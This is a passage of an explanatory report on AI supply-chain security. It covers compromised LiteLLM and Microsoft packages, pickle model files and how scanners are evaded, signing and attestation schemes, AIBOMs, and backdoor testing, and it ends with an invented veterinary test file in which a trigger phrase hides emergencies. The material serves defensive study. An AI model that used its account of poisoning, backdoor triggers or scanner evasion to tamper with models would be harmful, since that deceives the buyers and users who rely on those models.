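### Which checks would have worked

In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process. Checking where the release came from could have revealed this if LiteLLM had been using Trusted Publishing, which it adopted only after the attack. With that system, PyPI can attach an attestation to releases that come through an approved process, so a release without one would have stood out.

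In October, the same kind of check would have given false reassurance. The signature on the container image was genuine and correctly showed that LiteLLM's release process had produced the image, and an attestation naming that process would also have been correct. The October attack shows that Mozilla.ai's guide goes too far in saying that with Trusted Publishing "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package", at least if the account can change the release process.

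| Check by a user | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| Three-day wait | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| Signature or attestation | None to check | Passes |
| Comparison with public source | Finds added code | Finds added code |
| Advisory search on installation | Finds nothing at first | Finds nothing at first |
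| Short list of permitted network addresses | Stops the malware sending secrets to the attackers' address | The same |

Comparing the package with its source would have exposed the tampering both times, but in October it would have taken some care. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a suspicious line in the package's build settings that did not appear in LiteLLM's public code. Four other files also differed from the public code, but by a harmless change that also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. In addition, the public code tagged as version 1.107.0 contained the version number 1.108.0.

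An engineer who had saved her comparison of the previous release could have dismissed the four harmless files in a minute and concentrated on the new line. She would also have needed to examine the files that most users install, because the attackers had left the malicious programs out of the source archive that PyPI also offers.

In the third case, a month later, attackers took over Microsoft's official package for building AI agents and pushed two versions containing password-stealing malware in roughly half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Confirming the publisher would not have helped, since the package was Microsoft's. An attestation's value would depend on whether the attackers used Microsoft's own release process or bypassed it, as LiteLLM's two cases show. A pinned version would have kept the malware out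 either way.

### How long to wait before upgrading

Waiting before installing a new release, often called a dependency cooldown, gives other people time to find malware in it. PyPI uses three days in its examples, and the common installers pip and uv can enforce the wait automatically. Three days would have been enough to avoid either LiteLLM attack, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. In September 2026, Willison called cooldowns probably "our best defense right now", in the hope that someone else would spot an attack first.

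Waiting three days to install a new release helps only if someone examines it in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages, and in October one was the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release. An attacker who knows that most users wait can also write malware that stays inactive for a week.

The main drawback of waiting is that fixes arrive late, and this may be becoming a bigger problem. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. It now releases fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first, so that some organisations can upgrade before the details become public. Users of the public version have to upgrade quickly once the fix is released to them.

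In 2026, LiteLLM's users faced both vulnerabilities and malicious releases, sometimes within a few days. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that users should install a patch immediately. Six days later, the newest version was malware. LiteLLM told users to stay on an older version, 1.106.2, but it also planned to disclose another vulnerability on 27 October.

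| Date in 2026 | Event | A company that upgrades at once | A company that always waits three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Two malicious versions | May install malware | Avoids them |
| 15 October | Advice to patch immediately | Gets the fix | Stays exposed until the fix is three days old |
| 21 October | Malicious version 1.107.0 | May install malware | Avoids it |
| 27 October | Planned disclosure of another flaw | Gets the fix | Stays exposed until the fix is three days old |

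The best policy for most companies is to wait by default before installing new releases, with exceptions for security fixes. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already skip the waiting period for such fixes. An exception should cover only the version the advisory names. If an engineer had responded to the advice of 15 October by turning off the waiting period altogether, her machines could have installed the malicious release the following week.

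Before using an exception, she should compare the fixed version with its source and run it first on a machine that holds no valuable credentials. She should then record the advisory's number, the version, the time, and who approved the exception. If the flaw is in a feature the company doesn't use, the VEX reasoning applies and the fix can wait with the other updates.

### Model files that run code

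Loading a model can be as risky as installing a package. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has long saved models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to almost any function on the machine. The computer follows these instructions as it loads the file, so malicious code can run before the model receives any input.

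Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is much simpler. A file contains a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers, also stores weights as plain data.

A safer format doesn't make a model trustworthy, however. The weights can still contain a backdoor, and the program that reads them may have vulnerabilities. Some safetensors models also come with Python scripts that define their architecture, which the loading program will run if the user allows it. The engineer should read these scripts and pin them to one commit, because the developers could change them later without changing the weights.

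PyTorch's developers have also tried to make pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only weights and a few simple types of data. Users could already choose this restriction in earlier versions, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let malicious files get around it in version 2.5.1 and earlier. The due-diligence record should therefore include the loading program's version and settings as well as the model's hash.

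In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas, Christou and colleagues found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Model-file scanners look for suspicious instructions without loading the file, but the ones the researchers tested missed some known malicious models. Their tool identifies which functions a model legitimately needs and blocks the others. It stopped every malicious model in their test set but also failed to load about a fifth of the harmless ones.

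Scanners do worse against attackers who try to evade them. Liu, Meng and colleagues, in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), found 133 functions that a malicious pickle file could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89 per cent of them. They were looking for weaknesses, so the 89 per cent doesn't measure how many real malicious files a scanner would miss, and the scanners' makers may have fixed some of the gaps since. But, as with poisoning filters, an attacker can test a file on the same scanner before releasing it.

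If the cat company's base model is available only as a pickle file, an engineer should load it once on an isolated machine like those she uses to open new datasets, save the weights as safetensors, and then erase the machine. She should record in the pedigree the hashes of both files, the date, and the versions of the tools she used. She should also run a few hundred pictures through both versions on isolated machines and compare the answers. Matching answers suggest that the conversion worked, but any backdoor in the original weights will still be there.

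## Making the records verifiable with signatures and attestations

The cat company could fill in every field of its pedigrees correctly and then train its model on a different set of photographs, by accident or on purpose. A reader of the pedigrees would not notice, because nothing in a self-written record ties it to the files used in training.

Generating the record automatically doesn't solve this. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a public tool to generate an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which is an SBOM extended to models, datasets and training, for each of 97,940 models from Hugging Face. Every AIBOM had the required structure, but details such as the model's limitations and safety risks were often missing, because the tool could only rearrange what publishers had written on their pages. For the same reason, it would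 reproduce any false statements on those pages.

### Signing the files

The simplest remedy is to digitally sign the files themselves. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for doing this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A program hashes every file in the model's folder, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. One signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together.

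Signing normally requires a secret key, which the owner has to protect for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces it with a temporary one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The training job first logs in with an identity, such as the company's account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the identity to the temporary key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so a buyer can still check them after the certificate expires. But she has to specify whose signature she expects, because if she accepts any valid signature, an attacker can sign a malicious model under his own name.

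Files outside the manifest have no protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that publishers often change or add after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs prevents the attack, but this takes time for very large models. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), hashing on ordinary processors becomes impractical at every stage of work on models of a terabyte or more, and each round of fine-tuning requires a new signature.

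### Signing each step of the pipeline

A signature on the finished model shows who released the weights but not what went into them. To record the inputs, a developer can use in-toto, a framework in which whoever performs a step signs a statement listing the hashes of its input and output files. The project's owner signs a plan, called a layout, that lists the required steps, their order and who may sign for each. A verifier compares the statements with the layout and checks that the files leaving one step are the ones entering the next.

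These statements are only as good as the process that produces them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades that process for software builds:

- **Build level 1:** a statement exists that describes how someone built the software, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- **Build level 2:** a hosted build service, rather than a developer's own computer, generates and signs the statement.
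- **Build level 3:** the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the steps that users write.

If the cat company treated training as a build, a malicious training script might be able to forge the statement at level 2, but at level 3 it would first have to break the service's isolation. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports that developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning. A model trained on poisoned photographs can still reach level 3, because the levels do not grade the inputs.

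### Public logs and protected hardware

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. It uses the same kind of hash tree as a dataset archive, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect a deleted entry. If an employee secretly signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, but only if someone checks the log.

A signature from the people running the training machine doesn't help a buyer who distrusts them, since they could sign a statement containing any hash. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program running there and signs that hash, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The buyer can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer and compare the program's hash with that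 of a training program she has read.

The table sets out what each method proves.

| Method | What a successful check proves | Who can check | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | The named signer signed exactly these files | Anyone with the files and signature | The signer's control of its key or login; with Sigstore, also the login provider and certificate authority |
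| in-toto | Permitted parties signed for the required steps, and the files match from step to step | Anyone with the statements and layout | Each signer to record what really happened |
| SLSA level 3 | A named service built this file in the way the statement describes | Anyone with the file and statement | The build service and its isolation |
| Transparency log | The log contains this entry, and nobody has altered the earlier entries | Anyone with access to the log | The operator to show everyone the same log, unless outsiders compare copies |
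| Hardware attestation | A program with a known hash turned known inputs into this output | Anyone with the manufacturer's certificates | The chip, its manufacturer and the program |

The hardware behind these attestations has sometimes proved insecure. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from SGX, Intel's protected environment. With such a key, an attacker could sign a statement about a training run that never happened. Atlas excludes physical attacks on the hardware from its analysis, a serious omission if the person suspected of cheating owns the machine.

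Mathematical proofs of training don't require trusting a chip, but they are slow. Duddu and colleagues cite one for logistic regression, a far simpler method than a neural network, that took 72 seconds for a single pass through about 262,000 records.

### One chain, from photographs to AIBOM

Here is how the cat company might connect its records. Each row is a separate signed statement, and the hashes are invented and shortened.

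| Step | Signer | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept the dataset, 14 March | Data engineer | Downloaded photographs | Approved archive, 91af…27d0 |
| 2. Train, 20 March | Training service | Photographs, 91af…27d0; base model, 4c0e…b1d7; script, a72f…90c3 | Weights, c3d8…5e12 |
| 3. Sign the model, 20 March | Release manager | Weights, c3d8…5e12; configuration, 18bb…f406 | Signed manifest of both files |
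| 4. Test, 22 March | Test service | Weights, c3d8…5e12; test photographs, 52ab…08fe | 94.1 per cent correct |
| 5. Issue the AIBOM, 23 March | Release manager | Statements 1 to 4 | Signed AIBOM with all the hashes above |

The AIBOM also contains a hash of each earlier statement, so nobody can replace one without changing the AIBOM.

A buyer's engineer works backwards, starting with the signature on the AIBOM. She then hashes the weights she received and gets c3d8…5e12. The test statement contains the same hash, so the score of 94.1 per cent is for this model and not a better one. Next, she finds the training statement that lists these weights as its output, checks that the training service signed it, and compares the photographs it lists with the archive the data engineer approved.

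Suppose that on 18 March somebody replaced the archive in the company's storage with a version in which 300 dogs have yellow squares and the label "cat". The training service hashes the files it loads, so statement 2 contains e60b…44d1 instead of 91af…27d0. Every signature is still valid. The engineer finds the swap only when she compares the output of step 1 with the input of step 2. She can't tell from the hashes who changed the archive or why, since the hash could also have changed if an employee had compressed the same files again. The company has to find the file with the hash e60b…44d1 and look inside.

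If the attacker edits statement 2 to hide the change, its signature no longer verifies. If the company later gives an auditor a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on, the auditor can hash it and see that the hash doesn't match the signed record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built this check into a training platform. A verifier uploads a dataset and the signed in-toto record, and the platform compares the hashes.

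The checks would miss a swap that happened before 14 March, because the engineer would have approved the poisoned archive. They would also miss a swap if the training service copied the expected hash from a settings file instead of computing it. Hashing the files just before training still leaves a short gap in which somebody could swap them. Laminator closes this gap by hashing the data while reading it into protected memory.

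### Binding private data to a record

A hospital can't publish its patients' scans to let buyers check them against a hash. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AIBOM should emphasise "binding" data to the record instead of exposing it. The AIBOM contains the dataset's identifier, version and hash, the processing steps, and the conditions of access, while the data stays where it is. A regulator with a legal right to see the scans can hash them later and confirm that they match the record, but everyone else has to trust the description of the contents.

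A published hash reveals a little, because anyone with a copy of a dataset can hash it and check whether the developer used it. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing and giving that value only to the auditor.

Laminator can also produce a signed statement about a property of private data, such as the proportion of women in it. The buyer sees the proportion and the dataset's hash but none of the records. This is more useful than a hash alone, provided the buyer trusts the hardware and the program that calculated the proportion.

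### What the research systems cost

The published systems differ mainly in whom a verifier has to trust. With TAIBOM, the verifier trusts the people who sign the components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) links signed records of datasets and training code to the resulting weights, and links those weights to the finished system. Because the code records include known vulnerabilities, a company can trace a flaw in a training package to the models it affects. The paper reports no measurements of overhead. It lists detecting data poisoning as a use, but TAIBOM relies on comparing hashes, so it can catch a change to a known dataset but not poison that was there from the start.

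AIBoMGen shifts trust to the training platform, which observes each job and signs the record itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested it on jobs that took 13 to 231 seconds to train, and producing the record added an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds regardless of the job's length. These were small jobs on one machine, and hashing terabytes of data would take much longer. The bigger drawback is lost flexibility. Users can't run their own scripts, because a script might bypass the recording, and the prototype handles only certain TensorFlow tasks. The cat company could probably work within these limits, but a developer of language models could not.

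Atlas and Laminator rely on protected hardware. Atlas runs the pipeline inside Intel's TDX environment and puts the signed records in a transparency log. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. Its main gap is that support for attesting computation on graphics chips, which do most large-scale training, was incomplete.

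Laminator's overhead looks even smaller, at no more than 0.32 per cent of training time. But Duddu and colleagues compared it with training that was already running inside SGX, so the figure leaves out any slowdown from the protected environment itself. They also trained on an ordinary processor, and one model with only 2 million parameters took about 59 hours. Attesting a single answer from a finished model added between 39 and 3,955 per cent, because the answer itself could take less than a millisecond. Having the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, and using that key for each answer, reduced the extra time to between 17 and 117 per cent. (The paper's table prints these as 0.17 and 1.17 per cent, but its own timings give the larger figures.)

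Radanliev and colleagues' automated record-keeping system cut an analyst's time per check from 110 to 41 minutes, and they rebuilt software environments from its records with 98.7 per cent fidelity. Most of the testing took place in simulated or controlled settings. The fidelity figure covers only the software around a model, so it doesn't show that retraining the model would produce the same weights.

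### Runs that nobody can repeat exactly

For ordinary software, a verifier can often rebuild the program from its source and compare the hashes, which is better than trusting a statement. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass this test.

Training a model is harder to repeat. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these small differences grow over millions of steps. Radanliev and colleagues recommend recording the random seeds, numerical precision and hardware, so that an investigator can at least explain why two runs differ. An investigator can also compare the test scores of the original and retrained models, but a backdoored model may score just as well as a clean one. Evidence about a training run therefore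 has to be collected during the run.

Even converting a finished model can give different results on different machines. Many people run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A third party usually makes them, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover them. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded quantized-model repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to rebuild the file bit for bit under the study's protocol.

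They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. Most attempts failed when they used only the information on the model's page. When they supplied the missing compiler setting, which affects rounding, and the missing number format for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. The compiler setting that gave the same result on different processors changed a standard measure of quality by 0.06 per cent, within the margin of error.

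Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate one publisher's calibration file, which guides the compression, from the same text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. They found that without an exact rebuild, small changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could go undetected among the harmless differences between machines. Anyone who publishes a quantized model should therefore keep the calibration file and record its hash, along with the hash of the original weights, the tool's version, the compiler settings and the format of each part.

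### False inputs and stolen keys

A valid attestation shows origin and integrity but, like a hash, doesn't show that the data or code is harmless. AIBoMGen will accept a poisoned dataset if the files have the right format, and it will then produce a correct, signed record of training on it. Similarly, Duddu and colleagues point out that if a developer attests that it trained a model with a privacy technique, the attestation doesn't show that the code implements the technique correctly.

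Some entries never had independent evidence behind them. If the data engineer writes that volunteers consented to the use of their photographs, her signature shows only that she made the claim. The signature is still useful because she can't easily deny the claim later, but the buyer should ask to see the consent forms.

A thief with a signing key can produce false records that pass every check. The AIBoMGen prototype signs everything with one key, so its theft would cast doubt on every record the platform had issued. Companies can keep keys in dedicated hardware and replace them regularly. Temporary keys leave less to steal, but an attacker can target the login or the release process instead, as the attacker behind LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 did. A transparency log helps with recovery because it shows which signatures existed before the theft. Without one, the thief could backdate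 a record.

Withdrawing a bad record is harder than issuing it, because if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the attestations for every model trained on it need to be reviewed too. Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure for future work. In the meantime, the company should keep an index from each dataset's hash to the models that depend on it, and publish a signed notice when it withdraws a record.

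### What developers use in 2026

Model signing is now used in practice. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle that signs models automatically when their makers upload them. A signature added at upload lets users detect later changes to the model, but it doesn't show how the model was trained. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has published a guide to signing machine-learning files, with maturity levels for companies adopting it in stages.

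Fewer users check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found in July that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model was still manual. Red Hat, a business Linux company, ships a tool that can enforce the check automatically before the model starts.

Package indexes have made more progress with statements about how packages were built. PyPI accepts attestations for Python packages, and npm, the main JavaScript index, has a similar system. The source code behind the packages is signed less consistently. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion recorded code changes and found signatures on 17.59 per cent. Only 0.02 per cent of the signed changes used Sigstore or similar certificates, though the count includes many years before Sigstore existed.

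Signed records of whole training runs are much rarer. AIBoMGen, Atlas and Laminator are prototypes, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say AIBoMGen is not ready for production. The cat company can already sign its model and AIBOM with Sigstore and have its training service sign an in-toto statement for each run. Protected hardware would be worth the extra trouble mainly if a buyer doesn't trust the company or its cloud provider to report accurately what was run.

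## Writing the due-diligence file for pre-release testing

The due-diligence file collects the due-diligence records for one release. An outsider needs it to judge whether the tests were any good, because a signature on a test report can show that nobody has altered the report since its author signed it, but not how good the tests were. A buyer's engineer may open the file two years later, after the people who ran the tests have left. She should be able to see exactly what they tested, repeat the tests, work out what nobody tested, and find the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

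### The parts of the file

The file begins with the exact version and hash of every model, dataset and code package under test. The hash is needed because engineers can retrain a model and forget to change its version number. The file also records the settings, because two people who test the same weights with different system prompts may get quite different results. Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators, in its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, to report the model's version, its temperature (how random its answers are) and its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text).

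The next part of the file lists the threats the developer considered. Each entry should cite the tests that address the threat or explain why there are none. Without this list, a reader might see forty passed tests and not realise that they all check for the same kind of attack.

For each test, the file should record the tool's version, its settings, the examples used and the pass mark, which is the worst result the developer will accept. The developer should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly tells them to define what they are measuring before they start. It allows them to change prompts or scoring rules between runs if they record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If a language model grades the answers, they should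 compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. The guide covers automated tests of ability but not deliberate attacks on a model, so a security file can use its methods but also needs other tests.

The test data and test software need their own pedigrees. Tampered test data can hide a failure, and the attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 got in through a security scanner.

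The results should include every run, even failures, crashes and reruns. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of passing a test on each run. If the engineers run the test five times, they have a 67 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5). If they keep only a pass, the model will look as good as one that passes every time.

The known gaps section lists what nobody tested and why. An exception is a decision to release the product even though it breaks one of the developer's own rules. It needs an owner and an expiry date, because a temporary exception easily becomes permanent if nobody has to renew it. The sign-off should name a person rather than a team, so that readers know whom to ask. That person should have the authority to delay the release and preferably should not have run the tests.

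Finally, the file lists the events that require a retest and states how long the developer will keep the evidence. The developer has to keep the weights, test data and tools along with the report, because nobody can repeat a test from the report alone.

### What backdoor and robustness tests can show

In a behavioural test, the tester looks for a backdoor in the model's answers, without examining the weights. She adds a possible trigger to inputs that the model handles well and counts how many answers change. Because any extra text will change a few answers, she repeats the test with a harmless phrase of the same length and uses the difference between the two counts as evidence of a backdoor.

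The test covers only the phrases that testers try, so a pass means that none of those phrases worked as a trigger. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word phrases, and trying a million a second would take about three million years. Testers therefore need a rule for choosing phrases, such as taking those that appear unusually often with one label in the training data.

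The developer can measure how good the list is by having a colleague train several copies of the model, each with a different secret trigger, and asking the tester to find the triggers. "No backdoor found" is much stronger evidence if the same test found four of five planted backdoors.

Robustness tests check whether small changes to an input cause wrong answers. Random changes, such as spelling mistakes, give a fair idea of what ordinary users will experience, but they are weak evidence of how the model will hold up against attackers, who search for the changes that do the most damage. A test of resistance to attackers has to include a similar search, and the file should record how long it lasted and how much the searcher knew about the model. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs, mainly finds crashes and security holes in the software around the model.

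### What the official guides ask for

Three guides cover much of this subject. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), usually known as SP 800-218A, adds recommendations on AI to NIST's general guide to secure software. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published as European standard EN 304 223, separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, lists security controls for each phase of an AI project. The table covers its controls for training and evaluation.

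| Part of the file | Booth and colleagues | ETSI | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions and hashes | Hashes or signatures for the model and its components | Version control, an inventory and published hashes | Tampering checks on model code |
| Threats | Risk modelling that includes poisoning and supply-chain attacks | Threat modelling with regular reviews | A list of threats for each control |
| Tests and pass marks | Criteria for security checks; tests of all models | Security tests before release | Simulated attacks, fuzzing and adversarial examples |
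| Pedigree of test data and tools | Provenance of test data, where known | Protection of test data from unauthorised access | Tampering checks on test data |
| Results | Results and all issues found | Findings shared with the organisations that run the system | Documented test protocols |
| Known gaps | Parts that secure practices don't cover; data of unknown origin | Limitations, likely failures and unresolved threats | Nothing specific |
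| Exceptions | Reasons for waiving a requirement | Reasons for using a poorly documented component | Nothing specific |
| Sign-off | Human approval above a risk threshold, as an option | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Retest events | Retraining or new data sources | Major updates | Nothing specific |
| Retention | An archive of each release, with no set period | A stated retention time, with no minimum | Nothing specific |

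All three call for developers to consider data poisoning and to test a model before releasing it. Booth and colleagues and ETSI also agree that developers should check outside components and record where the training data came from. ETSI recommends that this record include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, so that a developer can tell whether a poisoning report concerns its data. ETSI also requires developers to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't just copy the scores from the model's web page.

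Booth and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and expect organisations to adapt it to their risks. They give testing high priority and archiving each release low priority. This ranking seems wrong for a due-diligence file, because nobody can repeat the tests without the archived files. They also suggest putting adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to fool the model, in both the training and test data. The developer should use different samples in each, or the model may pass because it has memorised the attacks.

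None of the three guides calls for a pass mark dated before the first result, a log of every run, a check that the training and test data don't overlap, an expiry date on each exception, or the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. A developer could follow all three and still produce a file that an outsider has to take on trust.

NIST's newer work fills some of these gaps, but much of it was still in draft in autumn 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models. NIST's February report, AI 800-3, offers a statistical method for measuring uncertainty in test scores, with data from 22 language models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft with a four-stage method for designing tests to suit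 one organisation's needs. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes voluntary templates for describing datasets and models to the public, leaving whole AI systems for later.

The most relevant document for this file, a set of security controls for developers, is still only planned. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists it in a series that will build on SP 800-218A. The project was called "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with a September executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so it is worth searching for both names.

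### Evidence for named threats: the AIRS framework

A developer can fill in a long form without learning much about a model's security. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this in three pilot studies at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, described in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*. The first, Smurf, produced a bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethics. It made models more transparent, but many entries repeated publishers' statements that nobody could check, and filling in the form by hand was too much work to repeat for many models.

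In the second pilot, OPAL, the researchers tried the form on the laboratory's own language-model platform and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information the publisher had never released. The researchers concluded that each question should relate to a particular threat and come with an explanation of its purpose, what a good answer looks like and what the reviewer should do next. They also wanted separate questions for developers, who know the training data, and for the organisations that run the model and maintain its servers. They would accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

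The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework. It starts from 22 threats based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and has 41 fields for evidence about them. For example, the evidence on whether someone has secretly edited the weights is a set of hashes, and the evidence on whether a model file runs malicious code includes a log of what the loading program accepted and blocked.

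In a test on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the loading program accepted an intact safetensors file, blocked a file in the riskier pickle format, and rejected a copy of the weights with one altered byte. It saved the outcomes as signed records.

The behavioural results were much weaker. One test measured how well a model predicted certain texts, to detect whether it had seen them in training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.646 with contaminated data and 0.512 in a control run. At a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms, it caught half of the contaminated items. But the matching figure for the control run was 26.7 per cent, although a test with no information should catch only about 5 per cent. With only 30 items, these figures are very uncertain. Nathanson and colleagues describe the tests as suitable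 "for triage and regression, not acceptance testing", meaning that a developer can use them to decide what to investigate or to notice a change between versions, but not to approve a release. The paper gives no results for the framework's backdoor test.

AIRS covers only text-based language models and leaves out the tools and data sources that a finished product connects to. Only eight of its 41 fields are mandatory, and they cover the model's identity, licence, hashes and safe loading, so a developer could complete them without testing the model's behaviour. Unlike Smurf, AIRS has no field for the sources of the training data. It is probably best to borrow its method of starting from a threat and asking what evidence would show whether it applies, while keeping full pedigrees for the datasets. The researchers found no fields for loading rules or behavioural tests in SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX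 1.6, so a developer may need to attach this evidence as separate files.

### A complete hypothetical file

In this invented example, a nine-person company sells a program that sorts pet owners' messages to veterinary clinics into "urgent" and "routine". For version 2.0, the company fine-tunes an open-weight language model on three outside datasets. The file first identifies the items under test.

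| Item | Version and hash | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Release 1.1, 3fa0…c811 | Downloaded from its maker on 1 June; training data **undisclosed** |
| Dataset A, pet-health questions | 1.2, 6c19…e470; edited copy 1.2a, 88d4…017e | 18,000 public messages |
| Dataset B, clinic messages | Delivery 3, b90c…5a26 | 9,000 messages from a contractor, with a code for each labeller |
| Dataset C, invented emergencies | 1.0, 04e7…d9f3 | 6,000 messages that a language model wrote; exact model **unknown** |
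| Training code | Commit 6b2e…90ad, with lock file | Company's own script and 61 outside packages |
| Candidate 1 | 71bb…20c4 | Trained on 15 June with A 1.2, B and C |
| Candidate 2 | e5a9…6f18 | Trained on 22 June with A 1.2a, B and C |
| Test set | 2.0, 2d76…b35f | 500 urgent and 1,500 routine messages from four other clinics; two vets agreed each label; never published |
| Test software | Commit 19f3…77c0, with lock file | Company's own scripts and one outside scanner, version 5.4 |

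The company wrote its test plan on 9 June and put the plan's hash in a public log that day. All tests used temperature 0 and system prompt 7.

| Test | Threat | Pass mark | Candidate 1, 16–17 June | Candidate 2, 23–24 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File hashes | Someone swaps a file | All match the signed list | All match | All match |
| 2. Model-file scan | The file runs malicious code | Safetensors only, no findings | Pass | Pass |
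| 3. Overlap | Test messages leak into training | No copies or near-copies | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| 4. Urgent messages | Poisoned or careless labels hide emergencies | 95 per cent confidence interval starts at 93 per cent or higher | 487 of 500 found; interval 95.6–98.5 per cent | 484 of 500 found; interval 94.9–98.0 per cent |
| 5. Routine messages | False alarms swamp the clinic | At most 10 per cent marked urgent | 5.9 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
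| 6. Trigger phrases | A backdoor hides emergencies | No phrase adds more than 5 missed emergencies per 100 | **Fail:** one phrase adds 31 | Worst phrase adds 2 |
| 7. Misspellings | Ordinary errors hide emergencies | At least 90 per cent of urgent messages found | 93.2 per cent | 92.6 per cent |

For test 6, the tester added 200 phrases, one at a time, to 100 urgent messages. Candidate 1 missed 3 of the 100 with no phrase added and 34 with "Sent from the clinic app" added. An engineer found that phrase in 412 messages in dataset A, 409 of them labelled "routine". The model had learned to treat the phrase as a sign that a message was routine, so somebody whose dog had just eaten poison could have waited hours for a reply. The most likely explanation is innocent, because the app had accepted only routine questions. The company could not rule out that someone had planted the phrase, so the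 file records the cause as "probable".

The engineer deleted the signature from dataset A and retrained the model. Retraining changed the weights, so the tester repeated all seven tests. For test 6, she also added 50 new phrases, because passing with the old list might only have shown that the company had fixed the one phrase it knew about. Candidate 2 found three fewer emergencies in test 4 than candidate 1 did. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the difference may be due to chance.

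These are the remaining entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Extra run, 24 June | A trial model without dataset C found 471 of 500 urgent messages (interval 91.8–95.9 per cent) and **failed** test 4 |
| Known gaps | No tests in languages other than English, or of messages with pictures. No search by a skilled attacker. Test 6 found four of five planted backdoors and missed one whose trigger was a double space. Nobody could check the base model's training data |
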